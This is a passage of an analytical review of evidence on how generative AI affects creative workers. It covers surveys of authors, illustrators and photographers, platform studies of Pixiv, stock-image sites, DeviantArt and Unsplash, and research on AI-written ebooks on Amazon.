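Go players have learned from AI without handing over their task, but features of the game made that more likely. They can't use AI to choose their moves during a fair match, so preparing with it helps only if it makes them better players, whereas a novelist can publish a paragraph the AI wrote. Most experiments that took ChatGPT away from people after creative tasks found that its benefits disappeared, and none of the studies of artists and designers above asked them to make a new piece without AI.

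Go also has a clear goal. A program can play millions of games against itself, find moves that people have overlooked, and show that they win. The AI tools that writers and artists use were trained mainly on human work, and writing and art have no final score to show that an unfamiliar plot is better than a familiar one. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems.

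Sameness also matters less in Go than in fiction, because a strong reply to an opening can still help a player win after many other players have learned it.

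## What creators say in surveys and interviews

Most writers and artists work unobserved, unlike professional Go players, whose recorded moves let researchers check what they have learned from AI. Researchers therefore usually have to ask writers and artists how they use AI or what they have lost because of it. Trade bodies, universities and AI companies have done so many times since 2024. The results differ a lot, partly because the surveys asked different people different questions.

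### What creators use AI for

The Society of Authors, a British trade body, invited its 12,500 members and other authors to take a survey in January 2024, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* reports that 787 people responded, and that 37% of translators and 25% of non-fiction writers had used AI to support their work. Literary Hub's *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work* gives the share among all respondents as 22%. It also reports that 31% had used AI for brainstorming, presumably of those who had used AI, since the figure is higher than 22%.

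About 8% of translators and 5% of illustrators said they had used AI because a publisher or other client asked them to.

Novelists seem to avoid using AI on their prose. Between February and May 2025, Clementine Collett, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran an anonymous survey of 258 published novelists, 90% of whom had traditional publishers, and 74 literary agents and other publishing professionals. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that 67% of the novelists never use AI. About 20% use it to look up facts and about 8% to edit text they wrote without it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

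These novelists disliked AI more the closer its task came to writing the book. The share who felt "extremely negative" was 30% for finding information, 43% for editing, 87% for writing short sections and 97% for writing a whole novel. If their answers are accurate, AI had little chance to inspire or replace any part of their own novels in early 2025, and any effect on them came mainly through the market.

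American artists say they use AI mostly for ideas, drafting, learning, collaboration and automating basic tasks, according to *Creative work in the age of generative AI*. Gallup also reports that artists use it mainly in the early stages, to experiment with ideas and try out versions quickly. In interviews quoted in *Who's driving?*, by Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, one creator said that AI "helps me out of the creative block", and another used it "to bounce ideas off of".

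Surveys by companies that sell AI tools report much heavier use. Envato, which sells design templates and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 creatives. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that 58% of them use AI every day and over half don't tell their clients. The difference from Collett's results may reflect the later date and the inclusion of designers rather than novelists, but Envato may also have reached many of its own customers. Only one in four respondents reported any financial benefit, which is easier to believe because a vendor had no reason to want that figure low.

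For *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), Adobe surveyed 1,433 creative professionals and creators, and studied job advertisements and people training for creative work. Adobe concludes that the evidence shows "redistribution rather than replacement". It sells AI tools to the people it surveyed, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### What they say they have lost

The two newest surveys of lost work come from British professional bodies. *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (PetaPixel, 2026) reports on the Association of Photographers' survey, and *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports on the Association of Illustrators' survey. The table lists them with the two earlier surveys.

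| Who ran the survey | When | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors | January 2024 | 787 writers, translators and illustrators | 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had lost work to AI |
| University of Cambridge | February–May 2025 | 258 published novelists | 39% said AI had already reduced their income |
| Association of Photographers | January 2026 | About 600 of its 3,000 members | 58% had lost work to AI |
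| Association of Illustrators | 2026 | 549 illustrators | 46% had lost work because a client chose AI |

The illustrators' figure was 14 percentage points higher than in 2025. More than half also said their income had fallen over the past 12 months, though the drop could have many causes.

AI has also changed the jobs that illustrators still get. More than 60% had received a brief or moodboard (a collage showing the look a client wants) made with AI, and 36% had been hired to copy an AI-generated picture. An illustrator who copies a picture is still paid and still does the drawing, but the composition and much of the style come from the AI. This is the opposite of the hope that AI would do the tedious work and leave the ideas to people.

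Many novelists are losing income from other work, even when they keep their readers. "Most authors do not earn enough from novels alone," Collett says, and they depend on jobs such as copywriting and translation that are "rapidly drying up". The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, so losing that second income could determine whether someone can afford to write another book. Novelists also reported competition from AI-generated books, including imitations that appeared on Amazon under the novelists' names.

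Musicians' answers are mostly about what might happen. Early in 2026, the photographers' and illustrators' associations, the Society of Authors, and bodies for musicians and performers published a joint report. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that it draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators. Particle.news' *UK Creatives Unveil AI Report Urging Statutory Licensing* reports that nearly three-quarters of UK musicians said unregulated generative AI threatens their ability to make a living. A musician could agree without having lost any work, and the word "unregulated" makes the question partly about policy.

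Some of the joint report's figures appear to be older than the report itself. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, the report includes the finding that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators have had commissions cancelled or redirected, the same percentages as in the Society of Authors' results from January 2024. According to the report, 43% of literary translators and 37% of the society's illustrators have also lost earnings because of AI.

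### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who have lost work to AI have more reason than others to fill in a survey about it. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the ten-minute online form for its 2026 survey, opens by mentioning reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles. The association says it will use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government, and asks people to share the link. It also invites responses from illustrators whom AI hasn't affected.

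Even a moderate difference in willingness to answer can distort the result. Suppose there are 10,000 illustrators, and 3,000 of them have lost work to AI. If 8% of those 3,000 fill in the form, and 4% of the other 7,000 do, the association gets 240 + 280 = 520 answers. It would then report that 46% have lost work, when the true share is 30%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real response rates.)

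The rise since 2025 is probably more reliable than the 46% figure, because a similar bias may have affected both years. But the question seems to cover any work people have *ever* lost to AI. If so, the share of the same people saying yes could only stay the same or rise, even if clients were turning to AI less often.

About 348 of the 600 photographers who responded had lost work, but another 2,400 members didn't respond. The share among all members would be 12% if none of those nonrespondents had lost work, and 92% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't narrow the range from the survey alone.

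The photographers' incomes are also a puzzle. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that the share who had lost work was the same as a year earlier, while the average reported loss more than doubled. Yet according to PetaPixel, respondents' incomes rose 10% over the year even as commissions declined. Perhaps they were doing fewer but better-paid jobs. A photographer who lost two jobs to AI and won three others would also truthfully report lost work. And those who did worst may have left the profession and so not been surveyed.

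People moving between groups can create a similar illusion. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey in which median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but fell for part-timers. If three full-timers earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, and the first loses clients and goes part-time, the median for full-timers rises from £30,000 to £35,000 even though nobody earns more.

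Creators may also be wrong about why they lost a job. Clients who stop calling rarely say whether the reason was AI, a smaller budget or a change of taste, so some creators will wrongly blame AI. Others will never hear about a commission that a magazine would have offered them if it hadn't used an AI-generated picture. The first error makes survey estimates of work lost to AI too high, and the second makes them too low. Records of jobs and earnings are a better guide to the net effect.

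*Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Cowan, 2026) describes a survey of 380 illustrators about their fees. ZURB's *The 21% who feel paid and what they have in common*, which appears to discuss the same survey, reports that around 60% said AI had affected their work or income in the past year. Only a third of those, or about 20% of everyone asked, said "significantly". "Affected" is vague and could include an illustrator who now finishes sketches faster, so the 60% figure doesn't show how many lost work or income.

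Repeated surveys will help most if they follow the same people. Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff.com's *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026) is the second in an annual series, with results due early in 2027. Unless the organizers can match people's answers across years, any difference between the two surveys' results could come from a change in who responded.

### What they expect

Creators are more pessimistic about AI's future effects than about its effects so far. In the Cambridge survey, 85% of novelists expected AI to reduce their income, more than twice the share who said it already had. Just over half (51%) thought AI was likely to eventually replace their work entirely. In the Society of Authors' survey a year earlier, 65% of fiction writers and 57% of non-fiction writers expected AI to hurt their future income from creative work.

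Collett's respondents thought genre fiction was in the most danger. Of everyone surveyed, including agents and publishers, 66% called romance authors "extremely threatened", compared with 61% for thriller writers and 60% for crime writers. Some imagined human-written novels becoming a luxury while AI-made fiction was cheap or free. Others hoped authors would write more experimental novels to prove that a person had written them.

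These forecasts come from people who know publishing well, but two-thirds of the novelists never use AI, and we can't learn from their answers what readers will buy. The forecasts could still affect how much people write. A novelist who expects to be replaced may not start the next book, which would be crowding out even if the AI-made competitor never sold a copy. A worried author might instead write faster to publish while there is still a market.

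### Writers who see AI as a collaborator or a rival

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) examines how writers' attitudes to AI relate to their working lives. The researchers used Prolific to recruit people in the United States with full-time, writing-focused jobs, and had 403 participants after removing careless and ineligible responses. Marketing was the most common industry (16%), followed by publishing (14%), and 8% worked in the arts, so most participants were in a very different position from Collett's novelists.

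Participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Three statements were about collaboration, including "To achieve positive results in work, I must collaborate with Generative AI," and six were about rivalry, including "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work." Participants also rated statements about productivity, such as "I managed my time well", and satisfaction, such as "I like doing the things I do at work." Varanasi and colleagues measured skill maintenance by asking whether people's effort to develop 21 skills, such as giving characters a voice, had changed since generative AI appeared.

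The table shows how many points higher each outcome was on the seven-point scale for someone who scored one point higher on collaboration or rivalry. The estimates adjust for the other attitude and for age, sex and education.

| | One point more collaboration | One point more rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +0.16 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Job satisfaction | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
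| Skill maintenance | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.23 |

Writers who saw AI as a collaborator felt more productive and more satisfied, and those who saw it as a rival put more effort into maintaining their skills. These links are weak, since both attitudes, together with age, sex and education, account for 11% of the variation in productivity, 5% in satisfaction and 7% in skill maintenance.

Varanasi and colleagues write that collaborating with AI leads to long-term skill deterioration, but their estimates don't show that. People who collaborated more reported putting no less effort into their skills overall, and slightly more into cognitive skills. The researchers also asked about effort and did not test how well participants could write.

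When Varanasi and colleagues sorted writers into four groups, the largest, with 146 people, saw AI as both a collaborator and a rival. This group reported putting the most effort into their skills. The 108 who saw AI as a collaborator but not much of a rival reported the highest productivity and satisfaction. Poets and authors were more often in the group that saw AI only as a rival, while technical and business writers leaned toward collaboration. The group sizes don't show how common each attitude is among writers generally, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with positive and negative views.

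This survey was cross-sectional, with each person answering once, so it can't establish what causes what. Seeing AI as a collaborator might make writers more productive, but writers whose work is going well may also feel more positive about a new tool. A good employer may also both encourage AI and treat its staff well, and 59% of writers who scored high on both attitudes said their workplace encouraged AI. Likewise, writers who already take great pride in their craft may be more likely both to practice it and to resent AI.

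Researchers can remove some of this selection by comparing each person with themselves over time, which cancels out any trait that stays constant. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* reports such a comparison for American artists. Those who often used AI were more satisfied with their jobs and also more burned out, but much of that pattern disappeared once the analysis accounted for stable differences between people. The same could easily be true of Varanasi and colleagues' results.

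### Whether creators describe their own part accurately

Creators answering surveys about lost work can be accurate only if they know what their clients did. Reporting their own use of AI should be easier, but the story writers Jo and Raghavan studied tended to claim even mostly AI-written stories as their own.

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released a study based on 1,250 interviews about AI at work, 125 of them with creative professionals. This data also comes from an AI vendor, and everyone interviewed already used AI regularly. An AI agent conducted the interviews. It asked people to describe their work, how AI fits into it, and a recent project. It also asked, "Who or what is driving the creative decisions in this process?"

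Vintar and colleagues noticed that people often described handing a lot of work to AI and then insisted that they were fully in charge. The researchers suspected that these people were deceiving themselves rather than lying. To test this, they asked nine creative professionals, eight of whom had more than 25 years' experience, to read 120 of the 125 interviews, excluding five with people who didn't do creative work or had unusual professions. The raters judged AI's share of the authorship and of the ideation, meaning the whole path from first idea to finished work, without seeing the interviewees' answers about who was in charge.

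AI's estimated share averaged 32 out of 100 for ideation and 24 for authorship. The scores varied widely, and the authorship score was 40 or more in a quarter of the interviews.

One freelance photographer and designer scored 90 on both. A clothing company had asked for red tape along the back slit of a dress and an embroidered heart, and Photoshop's AI helped add them in 15 minutes instead of a couple of hours. The freelancer claimed to be driving the creative decisions "most of the time". Vintar and colleagues present this as a large discrepancy, but the freelancer's claim is reasonable. The client chose the tape and the heart, and the freelancer kept changing the prompts until the picture matched. AI did most of the rendering, but 90% seems too high for its share of the credit for the ideas.

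The raters worked only from the interviews, without seeing the finished works, and many found the task difficult. Each field had just one rater, so a difference between, say, photographers and musicians may only reflect a difference between two raters. The design rater gave AI zero for authorship every time, reasoning that AI can't legally be an author, which lowers the overall average. The music rater considered a song's title less a part of the song than its lyrics, and so gave more credit to a musician who used AI for titles than to one who used it for lyrics.

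Vintar and colleagues also analyzed the wording of the interviews. They counted phrases such as "I use AI" as signs of AI's agency and phrases such as "I make decisions" as signs of the person's. The AI phrases were most common when people explained how AI fits into their process, and the human phrases became more common when they discussed who was in charge. But the questions could produce that pattern even if every answer is accurate, because people talk about what they are asked about, whether that is using AI or making decisions.

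The study reports that its results only "weakly support" the idea that creators underestimate AI's part. The interviewer never asked people to put a number on AI's contribution, so their answers can't be compared directly with the raters' figures of 32 and 24. Being in charge is also different from doing most of the work. A novelist who gets a third of their ideas from a chatbot and decides which ones to keep can truthfully claim to be in charge.

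## How AI-made images affect human artists on online platforms

Art-sharing sites keep a dated record of every post, whereas surveys of lost work cover only the people who answer them. Researchers can use these records to check whether human artists post less after AI-made images arrive. The most detailed study of this kind covers Pixiv, a site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Kim and colleagues analyzed about 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 to see whether AI-made images were crowding out artists who don't use AI.

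### The arrival of NovelAI on Pixiv

On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription service for AI-assisted writing. For as little as $10 a month, anyone could describe a picture and get it in the style popular on Pixiv. Other image generators were already available but mattered less there. By July 2025, 359,701 Pixiv posts had a NovelAI tag, compared with 11,617 for Midjourney and 10,577 for DALL-E.

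In November 2022, AI made about 22% of the illustrations posted on Pixiv but only 4% of the comics. One reason is that the generator's output varies randomly, so it might draw a character's guitar with a different strap each time. That doesn't matter in a single illustration, but it would look wrong from one comic panel to the next.

Illustrators who joined Pixiv after the launch made about 90% of the AI posts. Those who relied on AI posted about 15 times a month, roughly ten times as often as the average incumbent creator. Fewer than 0.5% of incumbents went on to post mostly AI work, although artists elsewhere have gained from adopting AI.

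Kim and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare illustrators, the exposed group, with comic artists, who were less exposed. They also controlled for changes in each franchise's popularity, so that a new *Naruto* series, for example, wouldn't distort the comparison.

### A small loss for each artist

Before the launch, illustrators' and comic artists' posting rates moved together. Afterward, illustrators fell behind by between 5% and 18%, depending on the month. The average effect was a coefficient of −0.107. It comes from a Poisson regression, a method suited to counts that are often zero, and it is on a logarithmic scale. To get a percentage:

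e^(−0.107) − 1 = 0.899 − 1 ≈ −0.101, or a fall of 10.1%

Incumbent illustrators' posts fell by 10.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%. These illustrators posted an average of 1.56 times a month, so the fall is about 0.16 posts a month, or one picture every six months. That would be hard to notice when following a single artist, but across the roughly 280,000 illustrators in the data in an average month, it adds up to about 44,000 fewer posts a month.

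Posting fell most among the busiest illustrators. Those in the top 1%, who had posted more than 12 times a month, posted about 15% less. Most of the others in the top half posted 7% to 10% less, while the bottom half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. They also warn that studies of popular artists alone will tend to exaggerate how much AI discourages artists in general.

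### Artists who sell their work

Kim and colleagues classed artists as commercial if more than half of their earlier posts linked to a site where artists make money, such as Patreon. Uploads by commercial illustrators fell by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators.

Each figure is a comparison with comic artists of the same kind, commercial or non-commercial. Commercial comic artists posted more over the same period, so the figures don't show that people who draw for money cut back most. The table uses the study's coefficients to put all four groups on one scale, with non-commercial comic artists as the baseline.

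| | Comic artists | Illustrators | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | 0 (baseline) | −9.4% | −9.4% |
| Commercial | +12.1% | −3.9% | −14.3% |

On this scale, commercial illustrators did better than non-commercial ones. The 14.3% figure is a good estimate of AI's effect only if commercial illustrators would have posted 12.1% more without AI, as commercial comic artists did. They may well have done so if demand for all kinds of paid art was growing.

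But people who sell comics can have their own reasons to post. For example, Kim and colleagues suggest that comic artists posted extra work in August 2022 to advertise at Comic Market, a fair for self-published art that was unusually large that summer. The additional fall for commercial illustrators is also only marginally significant when the count includes AI posts.

### Lost attention

One likely reason illustrators who don't use AI post less when others use it is that each picture gets less attention. Pixiv records when users bookmark a picture to add it to their own collection. After the launch, bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on how Kim and colleagues adjusted for a picture's age.

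That matters to artists who hope to turn viewers into paying subscribers and to those who just enjoy being noticed. The AI pictures were reasonably popular, getting about 63 bookmarks a month each in their first few months online, compared with 75 for human-made illustrations.

Dilution could account for much of the loss. If viewers made as many bookmarks on new illustrations as before, and AI images made up 22% of those illustrations but got slightly fewer bookmarks each, AI images would receive about 19% of all bookmarks on new illustrations. The estimated fall is larger than that, and some viewers may have stopped looking through illustrations or turned to comics instead.

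The comparison with comics can't show whether illustrators lost attention overall, because any extra visitors that AI pictures brought to Pixiv could have helped comics too. Suppose those visitors raised everyone's bookmarks by 10%, and competition then cut bookmarks for human illustrations by 30%. Illustrators would have 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 of their earlier bookmarks, a fall of 23%. The difference-in-differences estimate would be a 30% fall, because the method subtracts the gain that comics shared.

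### Competition within franchises

Most art on Pixiv features characters from existing franchises such as *Pokémon*, and AI users flocked to some franchises much more than others. Kim and colleagues measured this with an invasion index:

invasion index = monthly AI illustrations by newcomers after the launch ÷ monthly illustrations before the launch

An index of 0.5 means there was one new AI picture for every two illustrations that people used to post. The video game *Genshin Impact* had a high index, while the manga series *Jujutsu Kaisen* had one close to zero.

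An increase in the index from 0 to 0.5 is associated with a further fall of about 45% in human illustrators' bookmarks per picture and 7% in their uploads. The bookmark result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for uploads is weaker (p = 0.075). AI users chose which franchises to draw, so the index may partly reflect other differences between franchises. However, the comparison is between illustrators and comic artists within each franchise, so a game's declining popularity alone shouldn't produce this result.

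Artists seem to have tried to avoid competing with AI-made images. Kim and colleagues looked at the tags that describe a picture, such as "black hair" or "school uniform", and identified the 10% that AI users had moved into most heavily. These made up about 20% of the tags used by the illustrators whose usual tags left them most exposed to AI, and that share then fell by about 2 percentage points. Other illustrators began using them slightly more.

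The illustrators most exposed through their franchises also began drawing from more franchises, so someone who had drawn only *Pokémon* might start drawing *Naruto* too. Relative to less exposed illustrators, they worked on 0.06 more franchises a month, or one extra franchise in about one month out of 17.

Kim and colleagues interpret this as hedging against AI, but both changes could partly be regression to the mean. They chose the most exposed illustrators by their past habits, and people selected for an extreme habit tend to be less extreme later even if nothing has affected them. For example, an artist who drew nothing but *Genshin Impact* for a year can change only by drawing more varied subjects. This part of the study doesn't compare illustrators with comic artists, because comics use different tags.

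### What the Pixiv estimate may miss

Kim and colleagues studied only the first six months after the launch. They stopped at March 2023 because Pixiv introduced rules in May that restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI pictures. Artists may have adapted or given up since then. The comparison would also be harder to repeat with a generator that can keep a character consistent, because comic artists would then be exposed too.

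Even in 2022, AI image generators could affect some comic artists, since about 21% of them had posted illustrations more than 40% of the time. If AI also led comic artists to post 3% less, the true fall in posting by illustrators would be about 13% rather than 10.1%. The true fall would be smaller than 10.1% if viewers tired of AI pictures moved to comics and encouraged comic artists to post more.

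Pixiv asks users to label AI images and uses its own software to detect unlabeled ones. But researchers can't tell from the data when an artist asks NovelAI for a composition and then draws it by hand. The estimate therefore includes any such inspiration without separating it from other effects.

The study's most serious problem may be that it keeps each artist in the data only from their first post to their last, which leaves out the months after an artist quits. Suppose an illustrator posted two pictures every month through October 2022 and then gave up because of AI. Their true average from October to March is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33 a month, but their average in the data is still 2, so AI appears not to have affected them.

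When people who rarely post quit, it can look like an increase in posting. An illustrator who posts once in October and once in January averages 0.5 posts a month over the four months. If the same illustrator quits after October, only October counts, and the average is 1. So the 7% rise among the least active illustrators might mean that AI helped them or that more of them left. Counting how many illustrators and comic artists never posted again would help distinguish these explanations.

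### A market where customers pay

Most Pixiv artists don't sell their work, so a fall in posting doesn't necessarily mean a fall in income. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied artists who do sell their work, on one of the largest stock image sites. Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, such as a picture of a woman filling up her car for an article about gas prices. Customers pay a subscription, every image costs the same, and the artist gets a third of the price.

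In December 2022, the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labeled them. It kept AI images out of editorial content, which includes pictures of real brands, because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images could appear, with searches such as "Starbucks", where they mostly couldn't. Their data cover 1,841 search terms and about 3.3 million images.

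Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Goldberg, gives the newest estimates.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

The market grew, but sales of human-made images fell by more than a quarter. These images also became less likely to sell, so the drop wasn't only due to there being fewer of them. In the 2025 version of the study, total sales rose by just 39%, which suggests that the size of the market's growth is uncertain. The loss for human-made images was similar in both versions.

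The 29% drop in artists working without AI would include any who switched entirely to AI, so it doesn't show that 29% of the human artists were driven out. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not how often, though they think most images that sell do so only once.

The comparison has a weakness because the same photographer can supply both kinds of market. If someone photographs a Starbucks cup instead of a tennis ball, the tennis-ball market loses a picture and the Starbucks market gains one. The gap between the two markets grows by two pictures, even though the photographer produces as many as before. Goldberg and Lam got largely consistent results when they gave more weight to branded markets whose pictures were unlike those in the exposed markets, which makes this less of a concern.

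The average quality of human-made images rose by 2% in the latest estimates, apparently because weaker artists left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg says in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025). Quality here means similarity to what sold before AI arrived, according to a model that predicts sales from an image's content, so a photographer with an unusual style and few customers would count as weak.

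Human artists sometimes lost less where AI competition was greater. In the 2025 version, total production rose more in markets for pictures of humans than in other markets (about 145% versus 87%), mostly because of AI. Yet human-made production fell less there, by about 17% compared with 23%. The site requires a signed release for a recognizable person, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that photographers who have one can offer buyers something that AI sellers struggle to match. Like the illustrators on Pixiv, artists working without AI moved into niches.

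### Competition or protest

Artists might post less because AI images are taking their audience, because they are angry that a company trained AI on their work, or because they don't want the company to train on their future work. The remedy depends on the reason. Hiding AI images from viewers who don't want them could reduce competition, but it would do nothing for an artist who objects to training.

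The stock-image site announced its policy about six months before putting it into effect. During those months, production of human-made images in the exposed markets fell by about 14% relative to the branded markets. In the same version of the study, the fall after AI images arrived was about 20%. Much of the decline therefore came before AI images could have taken many sales on the site. Some artists may have cut production in protest, and others because they expected to lose customers.

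Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied the art site DeviantArt, which launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on November 11, 2022. DeviantArt initially included everyone's art in the training data unless they opted out. Many artists were furious, and some closed their accounts. Two days later the site reversed the default, but artists remained angry.

Lin compared 4,388 digital artists on DeviantArt with 559 artists who make physical objects such as jewelry and dolls. The site had featured all of them, and none posted AI work. After DeviantArt launched its AI image generator, DreamUp, the digital artists' posting fell 21% relative to the craft artists'. A simpler regression gives a 12% drop, which could be due to chance. Artists on the site who used AI posted 55% to 60% more.

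About 1,470 of the artists who didn't use AI also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. Among them, digital artists' posts fell by 24% on DeviantArt but by 6% on Instagram, where the true change could easily be zero. Lin concludes that these digital artists were still making art but keeping some of it off DeviantArt. Judging by the likes those pictures got on Instagram, the artists weren't holding back their best work in particular.

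If Lin is right, artists still make most of the pictures missing from DeviantArt but don't post them there, so their output hasn't fallen much. The site's visitors lose access to these pictures, including younger artists who might have learned from them. Researchers who looked only at DeviantArt would have wrongly concluded that the pictures were never made.

Lin also argues that competition for viewers wasn't the cause, because digital artists' pictures got about as many views as before. This evidence is weaker, because the estimate for views is so imprecise that it is compatible with a fall of nearly a quarter. By one measure, digital artists' pictures also got 22% fewer "favorites", although Lin attributes that to a few very popular works. DreamUp was released within months of several other image generators, so competition was increasing just as the training dispute broke out.

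In 2020, the free photo site Unsplash released 25,000 of its pictures for companies to train AI on, which makes it easier to isolate how training affects artists. Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and colleagues compared photographers whose work was in that dataset with similar photographers whose work wasn't. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports that those in the dataset went on to upload about 40% fewer new pictures and were more likely to leave the site. The reaction was stronger among professionals than casual users, and among people with more pictures in the dataset.

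Both groups faced the same AI-made pictures, so general competition from AI can't explain the difference between them. Their posting on Instagram didn't change significantly, which also suggests withholding. The gap in uploads widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion made it obvious what companies could do with training data. The researchers estimate that the dataset release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by about 4% over three years.

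Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons, however, and some may not have been protesting. Those in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training. Some may have realized that their pictures were worth money and stopped giving them away.

Artists also react to a site's position on AI. Compass Lexecon's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026) describes a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose of two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. The researchers argue that creators were responding to the message about AI's role, not to the generator's features or to how strictly Graffiti Kingdom enforced its ban. In NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*, they add that such decisions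 show people "how much their own skills and contributions will be valued".

An earlier version of that study offers some support for this. According to Lin, it found that artists published 40% to 50% fewer works on Lofter after the generator launched, and that the fall continued even after Lofter removed it. If the tool had been the problem, artists should have started to come back, unless they had settled somewhere else.

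But the message can't be completely separated from competition. When Huang and colleagues analyzed what creators wrote, the main concerns included being replaced by AI, its poor quality, and copyright infringement. An artist who leaves Lofter for fear of being replaced is reacting to expected competition, even if AI pictures haven't yet taken any of their viewers. The creators who cut back most on Lofter included those who also posted on other sites and so had somewhere to go. Graffiti Kingdom's gain may likewise include work that artists would otherwise have posted elsewhere, so a ban that helps one site may not increase the total amount of human art.

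The Pixiv study offers the best evidence for competition because it found that each illustration artists posted received fewer bookmarks. Viewers give the bookmarks, so a protest by artists wouldn't readily explain the drop. The fall in uploads is harder to interpret. An illustrator who sees AI versions of their favorite character everywhere may both lose viewers and get angry about AI training, so even the pattern across franchises could reflect a mix of competition and protest. Kim and colleagues also didn't follow artists to other sites, so some of the about 44,000 illustrations missing from Pixiv each month may have been posted elsewhere. Matching artists' accounts across sites, as Lin did, would show how many.

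## What AI has done to the market for books

Unlike most Pixiv artists, who post their pictures for free, people who publish ebooks on Amazon usually charge for them. Amazon has more than two-thirds of the global ebook market, and its self-publishing service lets anyone list a book at almost no cost. In 2026, two groups of researchers used data on Amazon's ebooks to study what happened once chatbots could write much of a book. One group found that established authors published as much of their own work as before, while the other found that novels without AI text made up a shrinking share of sales.

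### Three times as many new books

*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that Amazon's search pages listed about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month until mid-2022 and over 300,000 in late 2025. The busiest month for travel books in 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest in 2022. This is the latest version of the paper that treats writing a book as a decision to enter a market.

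Amazon disputes this, saying its internal metrics didn't show that much growth, but it would not share its figures, as FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026) reports. The number of new ISBNs, the identification numbers that traditional publishers use, fell between 2023 and 2024. But many self-published ebooks don't have an ISBN, so that count would miss much of the growth.

To see how many of the new books contained AI text, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. They counted a book as AI if Pangram flagged any part of the preview. The table uses the yearly totals in their May 2026 revision, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

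| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | New ebooks without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | close to 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

Nearly all the growth therefore came from books with AI text, and most of those books had few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measured usage by the number of customers who rated a book, adjusted to estimate the total six years after publication. Books with AI text got 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month, and their average star rating was 0.2 lower.

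Much of that gap exists because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight narrower categories, including US travel and romantasy (a mix of romance and fantasy). Among 2025 releases, books with AI text got 78% fewer ratings than books without it, but the difference shrank to 29% when they compared books by the same author. Even the 29% may exaggerate the harm AI does to a book, since authors might use AI mostly on the books they care least about.

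### What readers gained

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of how much AI books add to it has changed a lot between versions of their paper. In January 2026, they wrote that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. Their May revision put the gain at 7% for 2025, and in the latest version they say only that it was modest. The January and May figures differ partly because the first was a long-run projection, while the second compared one year's releases with and without the AI books.

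The gain was only 7%, even though AI books were more than half of all releases, because most of them had hardly any readers. Also, someone who reads an AI book instead of another book gains only as much as they prefer it to the other. AI mainly added books of middling popularity, and the 200 most-used new releases in each category and month were no more popular than before.

The 7% also depends on what books would have existed without AI, which nobody can observe. The calculation assumes that they are exactly the books with no AI text. If someone used AI but would have written the same book without it, the calculation overstates AI's effect.

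The latest version of the paper has "Usage" in its title where earlier versions had "Quality". "Usage" suits the evidence better, because the number of people who rated a book is a measure of its readership, not its quality.

### Authors who were already publishing

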